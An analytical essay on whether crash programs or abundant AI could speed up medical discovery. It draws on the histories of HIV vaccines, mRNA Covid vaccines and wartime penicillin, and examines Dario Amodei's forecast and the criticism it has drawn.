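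In the 1990s, three companies tested HIV vaccines made with proteins from the virus's outer envelope, with disappointing results. Merck then tried a viral vector vaccine, which looked promising in monkeys in 1998 and entered a human trial in 2004. The 2007 results showed that it did not work, with some evidence that it had made matters worse for some volunteers. Merck closed its entire HIV vaccine program. Lalani and colleagues cite an estimate of $15 billion for HIV vaccine research, about 45 times the pre-pandemic funding they counted for mRNA vaccines.

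The main obstacle to an HIV vaccine is biological. HIV mutates so quickly that an antibody against one strain often does nothing against another. The immune system also tends to attack the most conspicuous parts of a virus, a tendency called immunodominance. *Scientists are developing on-target HIV vaccines to avoid unhelpful immune responses* (aidsmap, 2026) reports that on HIV these parts act as decoys, because they vary most between strains. A successful vaccine would probably have to direct the immune system at the few parts that stay the same. Researchers have also been reluctant to try a weakened live virus, the approach behind many older vaccines, because HIV attacks the immune system itself. Most people recover from Covid-19, which showed early on that the immune system could defeat that virus, but almost nobody clears HIV unaided.

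HIV researchers now have the tools that worked in 2020. The HIV envelope protein belongs to the same broad class as the coronavirus spike, and scientists have designed stabilized versions of it and delivered some of them by mRNA. They are trying to use a series of different vaccines to guide the immune system step by step toward making broadly neutralizing antibodies, which work against many strains. After 14 years of research, one such vaccine produced these antibodies in about 44% of macaques in a study published in *Nature*, Pandey reported in *Experimental HIV Vaccine Shows Breakthrough Promise In Primate Study*.

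*Developing an HIV vaccine, one small step at a time* (de Miguel) reports that no HIV vaccine has yet been shown to protect people in a large trial. Gray (2026) expects the next efficacy trial to be at least five years away, which would put it in 2031 or later, at least 47 years after Heckler's announcement. The delay is due partly to biology and partly to other ways of preventing HIV, which are now so effective that it is hard to design a vaccine trial that is both ethical and informative.

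It is hard to see what a crash program would have achieved against HIV, though someone who credits money and organization could object that HIV never had a real one, since the $15 billion was spread over many years. Merck's vaccine had good animal data, so it might well have qualified for an Operation Warp Speed in 2004. The government would then have built factories for a vaccine that did not work. It would have benefited from learning of the failure sooner, but it would still not have known what to try next.

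### Bush's lesson from the war

Vannevar Bush, who ran the Office of Scientific Research and Development, drew a similar lesson from the Second World War. In his 1945 report *Science, The Endless Frontier*, he urged the government to fund basic research in peacetime. He argued in part that the agency's work had depended on existing basic knowledge, as Gross and Sampat explain in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (2022). Penicillin fits this description, since doctors had treated patients with it before the American program began. By Bush's reasoning, a country that funded only crash programs would eventually have little new science to use in them.

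Bush was campaigning for science funding when he wrote this, and Gross and Sampat warn that the policy aims of wartime leaders may have influenced their accounts. Casadevall also ends with an appeal for more basic research. Scientists have an obvious interest in the conclusion, though that doesn't make Bush or Casadevall wrong. Bush also didn't think that existing science explained everything. Shortly after the war he called the agency's experience a "richly suggestive guide for other undertakings", which would be odd if he thought its organization had hardly mattered.

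### Months of testing and years without funding

The timing of Moderna's work counts against the view that earlier discoveries explain most of the speed. Moderna designed its vaccine in a day, but 277 of the 343 days came after the first volunteer's injection, while the company ran trials and expanded production. Earlier research provided a good vaccine to test, but someone still had to pay for 30,000 volunteers and agree to build a factory early.

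In 2016, Moderna had a large federal award to develop a Zika vaccine on the same platform it later used for its Covid-19 vaccine. Four years later, no regulator had approved the Zika vaccine or any other mRNA product. Zika had faded by then, and with it the likely customers and the infections that a trial would need. Much of the knowledge was in place, but without the emergency, development moved far more slowly than it did in 2020.

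Money may also have determined how quickly the knowledge accumulated. IFP argues that mRNA vaccines could have arrived years earlier, because the main limit was "resourcing, rather than fundamental barriers of understanding or technology". In 1988, Robert Malone proposed using mRNA as a drug. The NIH and other funders turned down Karikó and Weissman's proposals, and leading journals rejected their 2005 paper as an "incremental improvement". The company they founded in 2006 ran out of money, and their university eventually licensed the patents to a small laboratory supplier for $300,000. As late as October 2019, BioNTech's stock market listing raised little more than half of what the company had originally sought.

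IFP has a good case that funders delayed the technology, but it goes too far in saying that nothing else did. Researchers were still improving the lipid particles in the 2010s, and they did not know how to stabilize a coronavirus spike until a few years before the pandemic. IFP also concedes that the skeptics' view was reasonable given what they knew. Related vaccines had failed against HIV, and mRNA was notoriously fragile. More money would probably have brought mRNA vaccines sooner, but funders could not easily have known that this was the neglected idea worth backing.

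Some of the delay had less to do with money than with researchers not knowing about earlier work. In 2007 and 2008 Luigi Warren, a researcher at Harvard, was trying to use mRNA to reprogram cells, but the cells kept rejecting it. He was close to giving up when a scientist in a nearby laboratory mentioned the work of Karikó and Weissman, who had published the solution in 2005.

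## The view that abundant machine intelligence would shorten the work

A colleague who had read every published paper would have sent Warren straight to the 2005 one. People who hold the third view think science is full of such missed connections, and that machines could find many of them. They can also object to using the crash programs as a guide, because those programs gave existing scientists money and urgent problems, but no government could produce thousands more first-rate scientists on demand. The historical record therefore can't show what a very large increase in intelligence would have done.

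Dario Amodei made the best-known case for this view in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. Amodei earlier worked in biology and neuroscience, and now runs the AI company Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in people believing this view.

### What Amodei means by powerful AI

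Those 5 to 10 years begin only once there is what Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". This would consist of millions of copies of an AI system, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. The system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, including biology. It could work for days or weeks without help on anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and running experiments through laboratory robots or human assistants.

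Amodei has in mind a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and invents new methods of measurement. He thinks biologists' long-standing complaint that AI can analyze their data but can't produce more or better data doesn't apply to this kind of AI.

With such a system, he expects medicine to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, prevent Alzheimer's, and perhaps double the human lifespan. He thinks cancer deaths and new cases could both fall by 95% or more. He admits that he used no rigorous method to make the list and that its details will almost certainly prove wrong.

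### Five limits on intelligence

Amodei does not think intelligence can do everything at once. Borrowing from economics, he notes that an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He uses the term "returns to intelligence" for how much a task gains from better thinking, which may be a lot or almost nothing, and he lists five factors that limit this gain.

| Limit | Example | Possible way around it |
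|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments must follow one another | Cell experiments that replace animal ones |
| Need for data | Physicists can't choose between theories without results from particle accelerators | Better instruments |
| Intrinsic complexity | In human metabolism it is very hard to isolate the effect of any one part | Tools that make precise changes in living things |
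| Constraints from humans | Laws on clinical trials; people's habits | Better trial systems, or places with less bureaucracy |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

Slow experiments, poor data and complexity are the main constraints in biological research, and human constraints become important later, in clinical trials. Amodei expects all of these to limit AI heavily at first, but he thinks AI will find ways around more and more of them over time.

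The mRNA platform is an example of this. Researchers invented a kind of vaccine that avoids the cell lines used to make conventional protein vaccines, without ever finding a way to speed up the cell lines themselves. But the invention took people decades, and Amodei's forecast depends on AI producing many like it within a few years.

By 2026 he expected more. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published that June, he suggested that AI simulation might soon replace many "expensive and slow experiments" in the clinical process. A hostile reply, *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, cites this passage as proof that he misunderstands biology.

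### The argument from overdue discoveries

Amodei bases his estimate of the speed-up mostly on the history of biology. A few discoveries, about one a year, arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. Most are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely. His examples include genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines, the gene-editing method CRISPR, and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors reprogram a patient's immune cells to attack cancer.

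Amodei thinks these discoveries depend on talent. A tiny number of researchers make them, and often the same people make several, which would be odd if they came mainly from luck or a long run of experiments. Many could have come years earlier. He writes that scientists had known of CRISPR, which bacteria use to defend themselves, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Successful projects were also often small and unpromising at the start, so money can't have mattered most. Many of the discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so a large enough workforce could pursue them in parallel.

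From this he guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. Ten a year for 5 to 10 years comes to 50 to 100 discoveries, which at today's rate would take 50 to 100 years. He stops short of predicting a hundredfold increase because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time.

Amodei's premise that a few tools drive half of the progress in biology is plausible, but he offers no measurement, and the count depends on what one calls a discovery. He lists mRNA vaccines as a single item, but they needed modified bases, lipid particles and a stabilized spike, which different groups worked out over about fifty years. Those groups did not have to wait for each other, which helps his case, but within each line of work one step led to the next.

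Repeated success is weaker evidence of talent than it looks. A scientist who has made one famous discovery gets money, equipment and good students, which make a second more likely. People also remember the small projects that succeeded, and nobody has counted the ones that failed.

CRISPR, his main example of delay, seems less overdue when its history is considered. In 1987 Japanese researchers reported strange repeated sequences in a bacterium's DNA but didn't know their function. In the early 2000s, when databases held enough viral DNA for comparison, others noticed that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses. An experiment in 2007 confirmed that the system protects bacteria, and the editing tool followed in 2012. Researchers in the 1980s could not have repurposed the system because no one had recognized it as an immune system. The avoidable delay was perhaps five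 years, plus any time a more perceptive researcher might have saved by noticing the viral match sooner.

An example from computing gives a similar figure. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's view that someone could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years before its 2017 publication. Gaps of two to five years are worth closing, especially if they occur at every step, but they are much shorter than 25 years.

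Discoveries also come late for different reasons, and better thinking would not prevent every delay. An AI model would have helped Warren at once. It might also have assessed Karikó and Weissman's proposals better than the funders did, but someone would still have had to pay for the laboratory. Researchers had to determine the coronavirus spike's pre-fusion shape by experiment, because no one could have learned it by reading.

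Old clues also look obvious once one of them has proved useful. In 2005 a reviewer saw many odd findings and had no good way to tell which would matter. A believer in abundant intelligence can answer that millions of AI researchers could follow every clue instead of choosing among them. That works where testing an idea takes only computing, but biology experiments also take lab time and money. Replying directly to Amodei, McCarty points out in *Levers for Biological Progress* that inserting DNA into cells takes up to a week, that nearly all molecular biology depends on that step, and that a single human gene costs several hundred dollars to make.

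AI could plausibly produce ten times as many good ideas, but making ten times as many discoveries would require running far more experiments or choosing them far better. Amodei expects AI to help choose experiments, and it probably would, but nobody knows by how much.

### What he says about trials and the Covid-19 vaccines

A discovery helps patients only after someone turns it into a treatment, and the stage of testing in people now takes a median of ten years. If that stage stayed as long, drugs that AI invented in the fifth year of Amodei's period would reach the public around the fifteenth. His forecast therefore requires much faster trials.

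He thinks better drugs would make trials faster, because he attributes much of the slowness to testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need very large trials to tell whether it does any good. When a drug works very well, its benefit is easier to see and it is easier to get approved. His example is the mRNA Covid-19 vaccines, which regulators cleared in nine months and, he says, arguably should have cleared in about two. He thinks his forecast holds with delays of around a year per drug, many drugs in testing at once, and a few attempts at each.

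This adds something important to the usual picture, in which better prediction helps companies avoid failures but does not speed up the drugs that succeed. If AI made drugs with much larger effects, it would prevent some failures and also speed up the successful drugs somewhat. The nine months are about right, counted from Moderna's first injection.

The two-month figure is harder to accept. Moderna gave its two doses four weeks apart, so a two-month process would have left about a month to observe fully vaccinated people and no time for a small trial before the large one. Regulators could have moved that fast only by accepting much weaker evidence. Perhaps they should have, with thousands of people dying every day, but that would have been a decision about risk, and more intelligence would not have replaced the lost weeks of observation.

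A large effect can also be slow to appear. A trial of a perfect drug for preventing Alzheimer's could not show a benefit until people in the comparison group fell ill. Amodei concedes a version of this in a footnote, saying that scientists might double the human lifespan within his period and not yet know it. He has since forecast one-year trials more generally. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* disputes this, arguing that recruiting patients and satisfying regulators would take as long as before.

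### AI's results in mathematics

When Amodei wrote his essay, he could point to only a few scientific successes for AI. By late 2026 there were many more, especially in mathematics. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, describes several. In May, AI disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős that had stood for 80 years. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released hundreds more results. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

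Patel changed his mind a week before that last proof. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was "at least the better part of a decade" away. On November 13 he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, then speed up its own development enough to equal the best experts in every field by 2030. Mathematics was a large part of the reason. Patel had once asked Amodei why models that knew so much never connected ideas from different fields to discover something new. In mathematics they now did so constantly, and one had solved Navier-Stokes in 88 hours.

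Others who follow the field expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would yield AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Patel says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that current models are still worse than people at almost everything. Amodei's timeline has therefore probably not started, even though AI has met one item in his definition, proving unsolved theorems.

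These results are strong evidence that AI models can do some of the thinking that research requires. The best mathematicians alive had tried some of these problems for decades, so lack of interest doesn't explain why those problems had stayed unsolved. The results also support Amodei's claim about missed connections, since much of the models' work combined known ideas that people had not put together.

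Mathematical results such as the Riemann proof are much weaker evidence about medicine, because checking a proof needs no experiment. Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks whether each step follows logically (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). It ran to 17 million lines. By the next day, independent mathematicians had verified every step with several proof-checking programs (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Drugs cannot be checked this way. However good the reasoning behind it, a model's prediction "is not the same as evidence that a drug will help patients", according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026).

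Fast checking also reduces the time lost to bad ideas. A model can try a huge number of approaches to a theorem and discard the failures within hours. In medicine, finding out that an idea is bad is often the slow and expensive part. About 45% of the drugs that reach phase 3 fail there, after years of work.

De Toffoli and Duede argue that the AI result on the Riemann Hypothesis hardly counts as a proof, because it gives people no understanding. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the result would fill 60,000 pages. A lack of understanding would matter less in medicine than in mathematics. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and a patient could happily take a drug that no human understood if a good trial showed that it was safe and effective.

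More importantly, people chose the problems. Frank (2026) points out in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* that the models received both the question and the history of human work on it. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence so far that AI can ask powerful questions of its own. Patel replies that AI solved a problem as hard as Navier-Stokes without that ability. That is a good answer for mathematics. But no one had posed the problem of turning a bacterial immune system into a gene-editing tool, and much of the achievement was recognizing that this could be tried.

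### Too fast for biology, or too cautious about AI

Predicting protein shapes, the part of biology most like mathematics, has already sped up in the way Amodei predicts. Proteins are long chains that fold into complicated shapes, and working out a single shape could take a doctoral student years. In July 2021 the AI company DeepMind released predicted shapes for every protein in the human body. People had needed about 50 years to do half of that work by hand, according to Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*. But DeepMind's system, AlphaFold, learned from a huge, clean public collection of shapes that biologists had measured, and its task had a clearly defined answer that scientists already knew how to check. Cancer research has no such collection, and "cancer" covers more than 200 diseases.

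McCarty thinks the same problem affects most of cell biology. Scientists still can't reliably predict whether a plant gene will make a working protein when they put it into *E. coli*, the best-studied microbe in the world. Hundreds of *E. coli*'s own genes have no known function. Amodei expects new tools to bring understanding, but McCarty argues that tools such as CRISPR come from an earlier understanding of cells, which researchers gain through slow experiments. For example, when Sam Rodriques ran a laboratory in London, his group spent six months discovering that a chemical from a rubber gasket was ruining one of its projects.

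However, some of McCarty's remedies sound a lot like Amodei's. One is to replace *E. coli*, which divides about every 20 minutes, with a salt-marsh bacterium that divides every 9.4 minutes. Another is to lower the price of DNA, which fell 200-fold in about 25 years but has not fallen since 2020. Clever people or machines could work on both. McCarty and Amodei disagree largely about how long it will take for such improvements to speed up biology.

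In the summer of 2026 Amodei wrote that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". No drug known to be AI-discovered had reached the market by then. This doesn't refute his forecast, which is about much more capable systems, but the forecast has not yet come true.

Some people who expect rapid progress in AI make the opposite complaint, that Amodei describes AI only somewhat smarter than the best humans and then, for no good reason, leaves it there for a decade. He grants in a footnote that AI will probably build better AI, but says other limits will make this matter less than one might think. His critics reply that such systems could put more thought into a single problem than civilization has ever put into any subject, and that it is hard to be sure they would overcome none of the limits. Better robots might run experiments ten times as fast, and far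 more computing power might let scientists simulate things they now have to test.

This is a fair extension of Amodei's own reasoning. If intelligence finds ways around its limits, it is not clear why the gain should stop at tenfold. He may have limited his forecast partly because, as he also writes, it is close to the fastest change society could absorb. But computing power alone can't simulate a process that nobody has measured, and Transformer notes that measuring what is inside a cell usually kills the cell, so researchers can't watch the same tumor cells evolve.

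Robots would help most where many experiments can run side by side. A thousand robots could look after a thousand groups of monkeys in a study of aging, but the study would still last as long as the monkeys lived. To finish sooner, researchers would need an early measurement that reliably predicts lifespan, which Amodei guesses may be the most important thing the field lacks. AI could help find one, but Transformer points out that confirming that it works in people would require data from human trials, which for now run at their usual speed.

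## Wartime penicillin: production succeeded while chemical synthesis failed

If crash programs mostly use up knowledge that already exists, they should do well on problems whose science is settled and badly on problems that still need a new idea. Penicillin offers a fairer test of this than comparing different programs, whose budgets, staff and decades all differ. During the Second World War, the United States tried to make the drug in two ways at once, by growing the mold that produces it and by building the molecule from simpler chemicals. The same committee oversaw both efforts, and several companies worked on both. Growing the mold worked far better.

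### From Fleming's dish to Florey's trip

On September 3, 1928, Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St. Mary's Hospital in London, came back from holiday and began sorting through old dishes of bacteria. One had a mold in it, and the area around the mold was clear of bacteria. Fleming found that fluid from the mold killed many dangerous bacteria, and named the active substance penicillin. Two assistants tried to isolate it, but it was too unstable. Fleming's 1929 paper mentioned medical treatment only in passing. The American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin* notes that penicillin's main use then seemed to be in the laboratory, for separating bacteria it killed from those it didn't.

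More than ten years passed before anyone purified penicillin. Fleming had no chemistry laboratory (Gerberi, 2024, *Alexander Fleming*), but Harold Raistrick, a professor of biochemistry, also tried and failed, so the chemistry was hard even for a specialist. Few other people were looking for drugs like it. For 20 years after 1910, the only ones that worked against bacteria were two related treatments for syphilis (Gaynes, 2017, *The Discovery of Penicillin*). Long searches for others had found nothing, and by the early 1930s most researchers had lost interest. Sulfa drugs revived that interest when they reached the market later that decade.

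In 1939 Ernst Chain, a biochemist in Howard Florey's department at Oxford, found Fleming's paper while reading about natural substances that kill bacteria. The department already had Fleming's mold, because an earlier professor had asked for a sample for a different experiment. Some of the ten years were avoidable, since the paper and the mold had both been available for years. This looks like another of the missed connections that people who stress intelligence have in mind. But probably not all of the ten years were avoidable, because someone who made the connection sooner would still have had to purify the drug. Norman Heatley extracted the penicillin from the mold broth into a solvent and then back into water, and Edward Abraham removed more impurities with a form of chromatography that chemists had only recently discovered.

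The Oxford team then infected eight mice with deadly bacteria and gave four of them penicillin. By the next morning, only the four treated mice were alive. (Gaynes dates the experiment to May 1939, but the American Chemical Society's date of 1940 fits better with the publication of the results that August.) On February 12, 1941, Albert Alexander, a policeman, became the first patient. The drug was so scarce that the team recovered it from his urine and reinjected it, according to National Geographic's *How World War II put penicillin into every pharmacy* (2020). He improved within days, but the supply ran out and he died.

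Later patients did better, so by the summer of 1941 the team had good reason to think penicillin worked, but they had no way to produce it in large amounts. British chemical companies were fully occupied with the war, so Florey and Heatley took the mold to the United States.

### Food, strains and tanks

American officials sent them to a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, that specialized in fermentation, the use of microbes to make chemicals. The department's scientists had studied molds for this purpose since 1916. In 1935 some of them patented a way to grow mold throughout a liquid instead of only on its surface, according to Shao's *From Small Wonder to Big Salvation*, a student history that draws on the work of historian Peter Neushul. Pfizer had used a similar method since 1923 to make citric acid from a different mold, according to Swann's *The Search for Synthetic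 Penicillin during World War II* (1983). The production effort therefore began with considerable relevant experience.

The first big gain came from feeding the mold better. Andrew Moyer, a chemist at Peoria, added corn steep liquor, a nutrient-rich by-product of corn milling. The laboratory had been looking for a use for the liquor and tried it in almost everything it fermented. By November 26, 1941, the yield had increased tenfold, according to the Agricultural Research Service's *The Rescue of Penicillin*, and using milk sugar doubled it again. Later the laboratory raised the yield further by adding chemicals such as phenylacetic acid, which the mold could build into penicillin.

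The mold was a bigger difficulty. Fleming's strain was rare. The department's mold expert had 1,000 *Penicillium* strains, and only one other made penicillin. Fleming's strain also produced only traces of the drug when it grew below the surface. Kenneth Raper's group at Peoria tested others until they found one that grew and produced acceptably well below the surface. People then sent in soil samples from around the world in the hope of finding a better strain. The best one came from a moldy cantaloupe in a Peoria market.

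Gaynes writes that the cantaloupe strain made six times as much penicillin as Fleming's, while a Macmillan biology textbook says more than 200 times. The lower figure seems more likely for the strain by itself. Multiplying a sixfold gain by the tenfold and twofold gains from better food gives a 120-fold gain, close to the 150-fold improvement that Robert Coghill, Peoria's head of fermentation, claimed in 1944 for all his laboratory's methods together. The textbook's figure may include the higher-yielding mutants that researchers elsewhere produced from the strain with X-rays and ultraviolet light.

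Then the companies had to grow the mold in bulk. Mold grown on the surface of a liquid forms a mat, so doubling the output means doubling the number of flasks. In a deep tank the mold can grow throughout the liquid, and one 10,000-gallon tank holds about as much as 38,000 one-liter flasks. But the mold needs air, which doesn't reach the bottom of a tank on its own, so engineers pumped in sterile air and stirred the mixture constantly. The air made the corn steep liquor foam badly until Squibb, one of the drug companies, found an additive that prevented it. The tanks also needed new cooling systems.

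Stray bacteria were the worst danger because they could destroy all the penicillin in a batch within three hours, according to Time's *Science* column in mid-1944. Even an uncontaminated batch was only a few thousandths of one percent penicillin, and companies could lose two-thirds of that during purification. Still, the tanks saved a great deal of labor and cut the mold's minimum growing time from six days to three. On March 1, 1944, Pfizer opened the first large commercial plant to use them, in Brooklyn.

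### Persuading the companies

Florey spent part of 1941 visiting American drug companies, with disappointing results. Some had done a little work on penicillin, but only a few patients had received it, and nobody knew how to make it in large quantities. Florey then turned to an old friend, A. N. Richards, who chaired the Committee on Medical Research, the medical branch of the wartime research agency.

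Richards called the companies to meetings in October and November but got no firm promises. At a third meeting, ten days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Coghill reported the tenfold yield with corn steep liquor. George Merck, the head of Merck, had doubted that fermentation could ever produce enough. He now said that if his own laboratories could confirm the results, "industry would do it". It is hard to say whether the yield or the attack persuaded him, and Shao also leaves the question open.

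The committee offered the companies little money for this work, but it passed technical information between them, helped them get equipment, and negotiated antitrust waivers so that they could cooperate. The companies could not expect a strong patent on penicillin either, because it was a known natural substance, although they could patent ways of making it. Gross and Sampat conclude that patriotism, reputation and competition motivated the companies to pay for their own early production work.

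In 1943 the War Production Board, which controlled scarce industrial materials, took charge of expanding production. It considered more than 175 companies, chose 21, and gave them priority for building materials. Swann cites a later government count in which 13 companies paid for their own plants, four had theirs fully paid for by the government, and two combined their own money with federal support. Time put the total spent on plants at $20 million. As with Pfizer in 2020, private companies took much of the financial risk, while the government helped mainly by directing scarce supplies to the chosen factories.

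### Rationing and testing

Penicillin was so scarce at first that the companies let the Committee on Medical Research organize all the testing. They gave the committee the drug for free and later sold it at cost. A panel under Chester Keefer, a Boston physician, sent penicillin to hospitals without charge, and in return the doctors had to write a detailed report on each patient. The first supplies went to recognized experts. By June 1943 there was enough for 22 groups of doctors around the country, according to Time's *Medicine* column.

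Keefer allowed civilians penicillin only when other treatments had failed. When families wrote to beg for it, he told them to have the patient's doctor send a full file so that the panel could decide on medical grounds. The panel eventually collected reports on more than 10,000 patients this way, while the army ran its own studies on wounded soldiers.

Case reports are usually weak evidence because many patients recover anyway. These were much stronger because Keefer's rule selected patients who had already failed to recover on another treatment. Rationing therefore let doctors learn which infections penicillin could treat while production was still growing, and the factories did not have to wait for testing to finish.

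### Output and price

Published figures for penicillin production in 1943 conflict. Gross and Sampat, following a 1946 history, give an output of 425 million units for December. That figure can't be right, because the American Chemical Society puts production for the whole year at 21 billion units, an average of 1.75 billion a month, and output was rising fast, so December should have been well above the average.

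The blog post *Roy S Koch "shows me the money" on wartime penicillin* (2013) provides another check. It reproduces company figures from a 1958 federal report, which add up to about 12 billion units for January 1944 alone. The 425 million figure almost certainly belongs to the middle of 1943, because *Time* reported that output in May 1944 was 100 billion units, 250 times that of a year earlier, which implies 400 million for May 1943.

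A seriously ill patient needed about a million units, so the corrected figures also show roughly how many people each month's production could treat.

| Month | US output (units) | Patients it could treat | Price of 100,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1943 | About 400 million | 400 | About $20 |
| January 1944 | About 12 billion | 12,000 | |
| May 1944 | 100 billion | 100,000 | About $3.50 |
| June 1944 | 117.5 billion | 117,500 | |
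| June 1945 | Nearly 650 billion | 650,000 | Under $1 |

The $3.50 comes from Time's price of $35 for a million-unit treatment. By 1949 the price was below ten cents.

These numbers also suggest that penicillin was still scarce in 1943, contrary to a common claim. Gaynes writes that supply met the Allied forces' needs by September 1943, and Gross and Sampat write that it also met civilian demand that year. But all the penicillin made in 1943 would have treated about 21,000 seriously ill people. At the end of May 1943, the US Army's supply command reported that it had only enough for experiments (ASF 1943). Time reported in mid-1944 that production was "still far behind demand", and American pharmacies could not sell penicillin through normal channels until March 15, 1945. The big increase in production came in the first half of 1944, just in time for the invasion of France in June.

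Other countries had access to much of the same published science but made far less penicillin. French researchers produced enough for about 30 patients by the end of the war. In the occupied Netherlands, scientists at a yeast company worked in secret from Fleming's 1929 paper and a smuggled Swiss journal, growing mold in milk bottles. German scientists had made penicillin by October 1944, but Allied bombing prevented mass production. Gerberi quotes a historian who also blames German "infighting, greed and poor organization". The comparison suggests that published knowledge was not enough, but it is limited evidence about American management, because American factories faced neither occupation nor air raids.

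### The search for a synthetic drug

Many people expected chemical synthesis to make fermentation unnecessary. A factory that could make penicillin from ordinary chemicals would avoid unreliable mold and contaminated tanks. According to Gross and Sampat, some scientists promised results within months. The army's May 1943 report was more cautious, but it also expressed hope that synthesis might solve the supply problem quickly.

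Late in 1943 the wartime research agency signed contracts for work on synthesizing penicillin with drug and chemical companies, including Merck, Pfizer and Squibb, and with two universities, Cornell and Michigan. The Department of Agriculture also took part. The contracts provided no money. They were meant to settle who would own any inventions and to let the groups share results, since several companies had already started on their own. British chemists at Oxford and elsewhere worked on the same problem. John Sheehan, an American chemist who synthesized penicillin after these efforts had failed, estimated that at least 1,000 chemists took part.

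To plan a synthesis of penicillin, chemists needed to know which atoms it contained and how those atoms were connected, but early samples were too impure to show this reliably. Penicillin contains both sulfur and nitrogen. The Oxford group published formulas that left out sulfur, although one of their own tests had pointed to it. Swann suggests that they may have trusted earlier papers, which said that penicillin had none. As late as September 1943, a trade newspaper, Drug Trade News, reported that some chemists doubted whether pure penicillin contained nitrogen.

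The usual approach was to break penicillin into pieces, identify them and work out how they had fitted together. This used up the drug when doctors urgently needed it, and it made the chemists depend on the fermentation program they were supposed to replace. Gross and Sampat list the difficulty of getting enough penicillin among the causes of failure. Wartime secrecy also hindered the work, because the British and American groups did not share all they knew.

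In January 1944 Merck's chemists joined one of the known pieces to another compound and got a mixture containing a trace of penicillin. An Oxford group did the same in March. Success must have looked close for a few weeks, but nobody could raise the yield to a useful level. In April, Drug Trade News quoted Roger Adams, one of the program's advisers, as saying that synthesis was not "just around corner".

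Dorothy Hodgkin and her colleagues at Oxford determined penicillin's structure in 1945 by X-ray crystallography, a method of locating atoms from the way a crystal scatters X-rays. The molecule has a ring of four atoms at its center that breaks open very easily. This explained much of the difficulty of synthesizing penicillin, because chemists had to close the ring without using anything harsh enough to open it again. By then fermentation was producing hundreds of billions of units a month, and the government ended the synthesis program.

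Sheehan made a penicillin from scratch in 1957, after nine years of work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. This was far too late to compete with the mold on price, but the chemistry proved useful in another way. In 1959 researchers reported finding the molecule's core, without its usual side chain, in penicillin fermentations. Chemists could attach new side chains to this core to make semi-synthetic penicillins, which the mold could not produce. Swann credits the wartime research with having "paved the way" for them.

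### Was it a fair test?

On its face, the result supports people who stress earlier discoveries. Fermentation experts had decades of experience to build on, and they increased output more than a thousandfold in about two years. The chemists lacked one essential piece of knowledge, and many very able people could not supply the drug without it. They included Robert Robinson and Robert Woodward, who both later won Nobel Prizes, so a shortage of talent does not convincingly explain the failure.

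Fermentation was not entirely routine, however. In 1941 nobody had a strain that made useful amounts of penicillin in a tank, so George Merck had reason to be pessimistic. The cantaloupe strain was a lucky find, although testing molds from all over the world gave researchers a good chance of finding one like it. The engineers also had to solve problems with foam, aeration and purification, for which their experience with citric acid had only partly prepared them.

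Fermentation and synthesis also differed in whether partial progress was useful, which had little to do with how well anyone understood them. Producers could improve fermentation a little at a time. A batch took days to grow, they could test how much penicillin it contained, and any gain immediately meant more medicine. A chemist who had completed nine of the ten steps in a synthesis still had nothing to give a patient, and a synthesis that yielded only a trace of penicillin was almost as useless. Urgency and extra staff may help more with work that can be improved gradually.

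The government also supported fermentation more than synthesis. It gave the fermentation companies scarce materials and paid for some of their factories, while the synthesis contracts carried no funds. The joint synthesis program had lasted less than two years when the war ended. With more money and time it might have succeeded before 1957, but probably not quickly, since Sheehan needed nine years even with the structure already known.

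The wartime chemists did work out penicillin's structure by 1945, having begun with an unknown substance. The discovery came too late to help with the war, but it counts against the view that crash efforts can only apply existing knowledge.

Coordination between government, industry and universities is a reasonable explanation for the success of the fermentation program, but it does not explain why many of the same companies, under the same committee, got so much less from chemical synthesis. The Good Science Project, which campaigns for better research funding, argues that penicillin succeeded because of this coordination, and that without it the drug might have come much too late for the estimated 100,000 Allied soldiers treated between the invasion of France and Germany's surrender.

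In 1943 many experts thought synthesizing penicillin would be quicker than fermenting it, although in hindsight fermentation was obviously the problem they already understood. This misjudgment is perhaps the most useful part of the case, because anyone who wants to reserve crash programs for well-understood problems has to identify them in advance, and the best chemists and drug companies of the time could not reliably do so.

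### The cost of a rival

That uncertainty was a good reason to try both routes, but it may have slowed fermentation, the one that worked. A fermentation plant built in 1943 could become worthless if chemists found a cheap synthesis the next year. Gross and Sampat report Neushul's argument that fear of this held back investment in factories. The American Chemical Society also mentions the concern but notes that new companies kept joining the effort.

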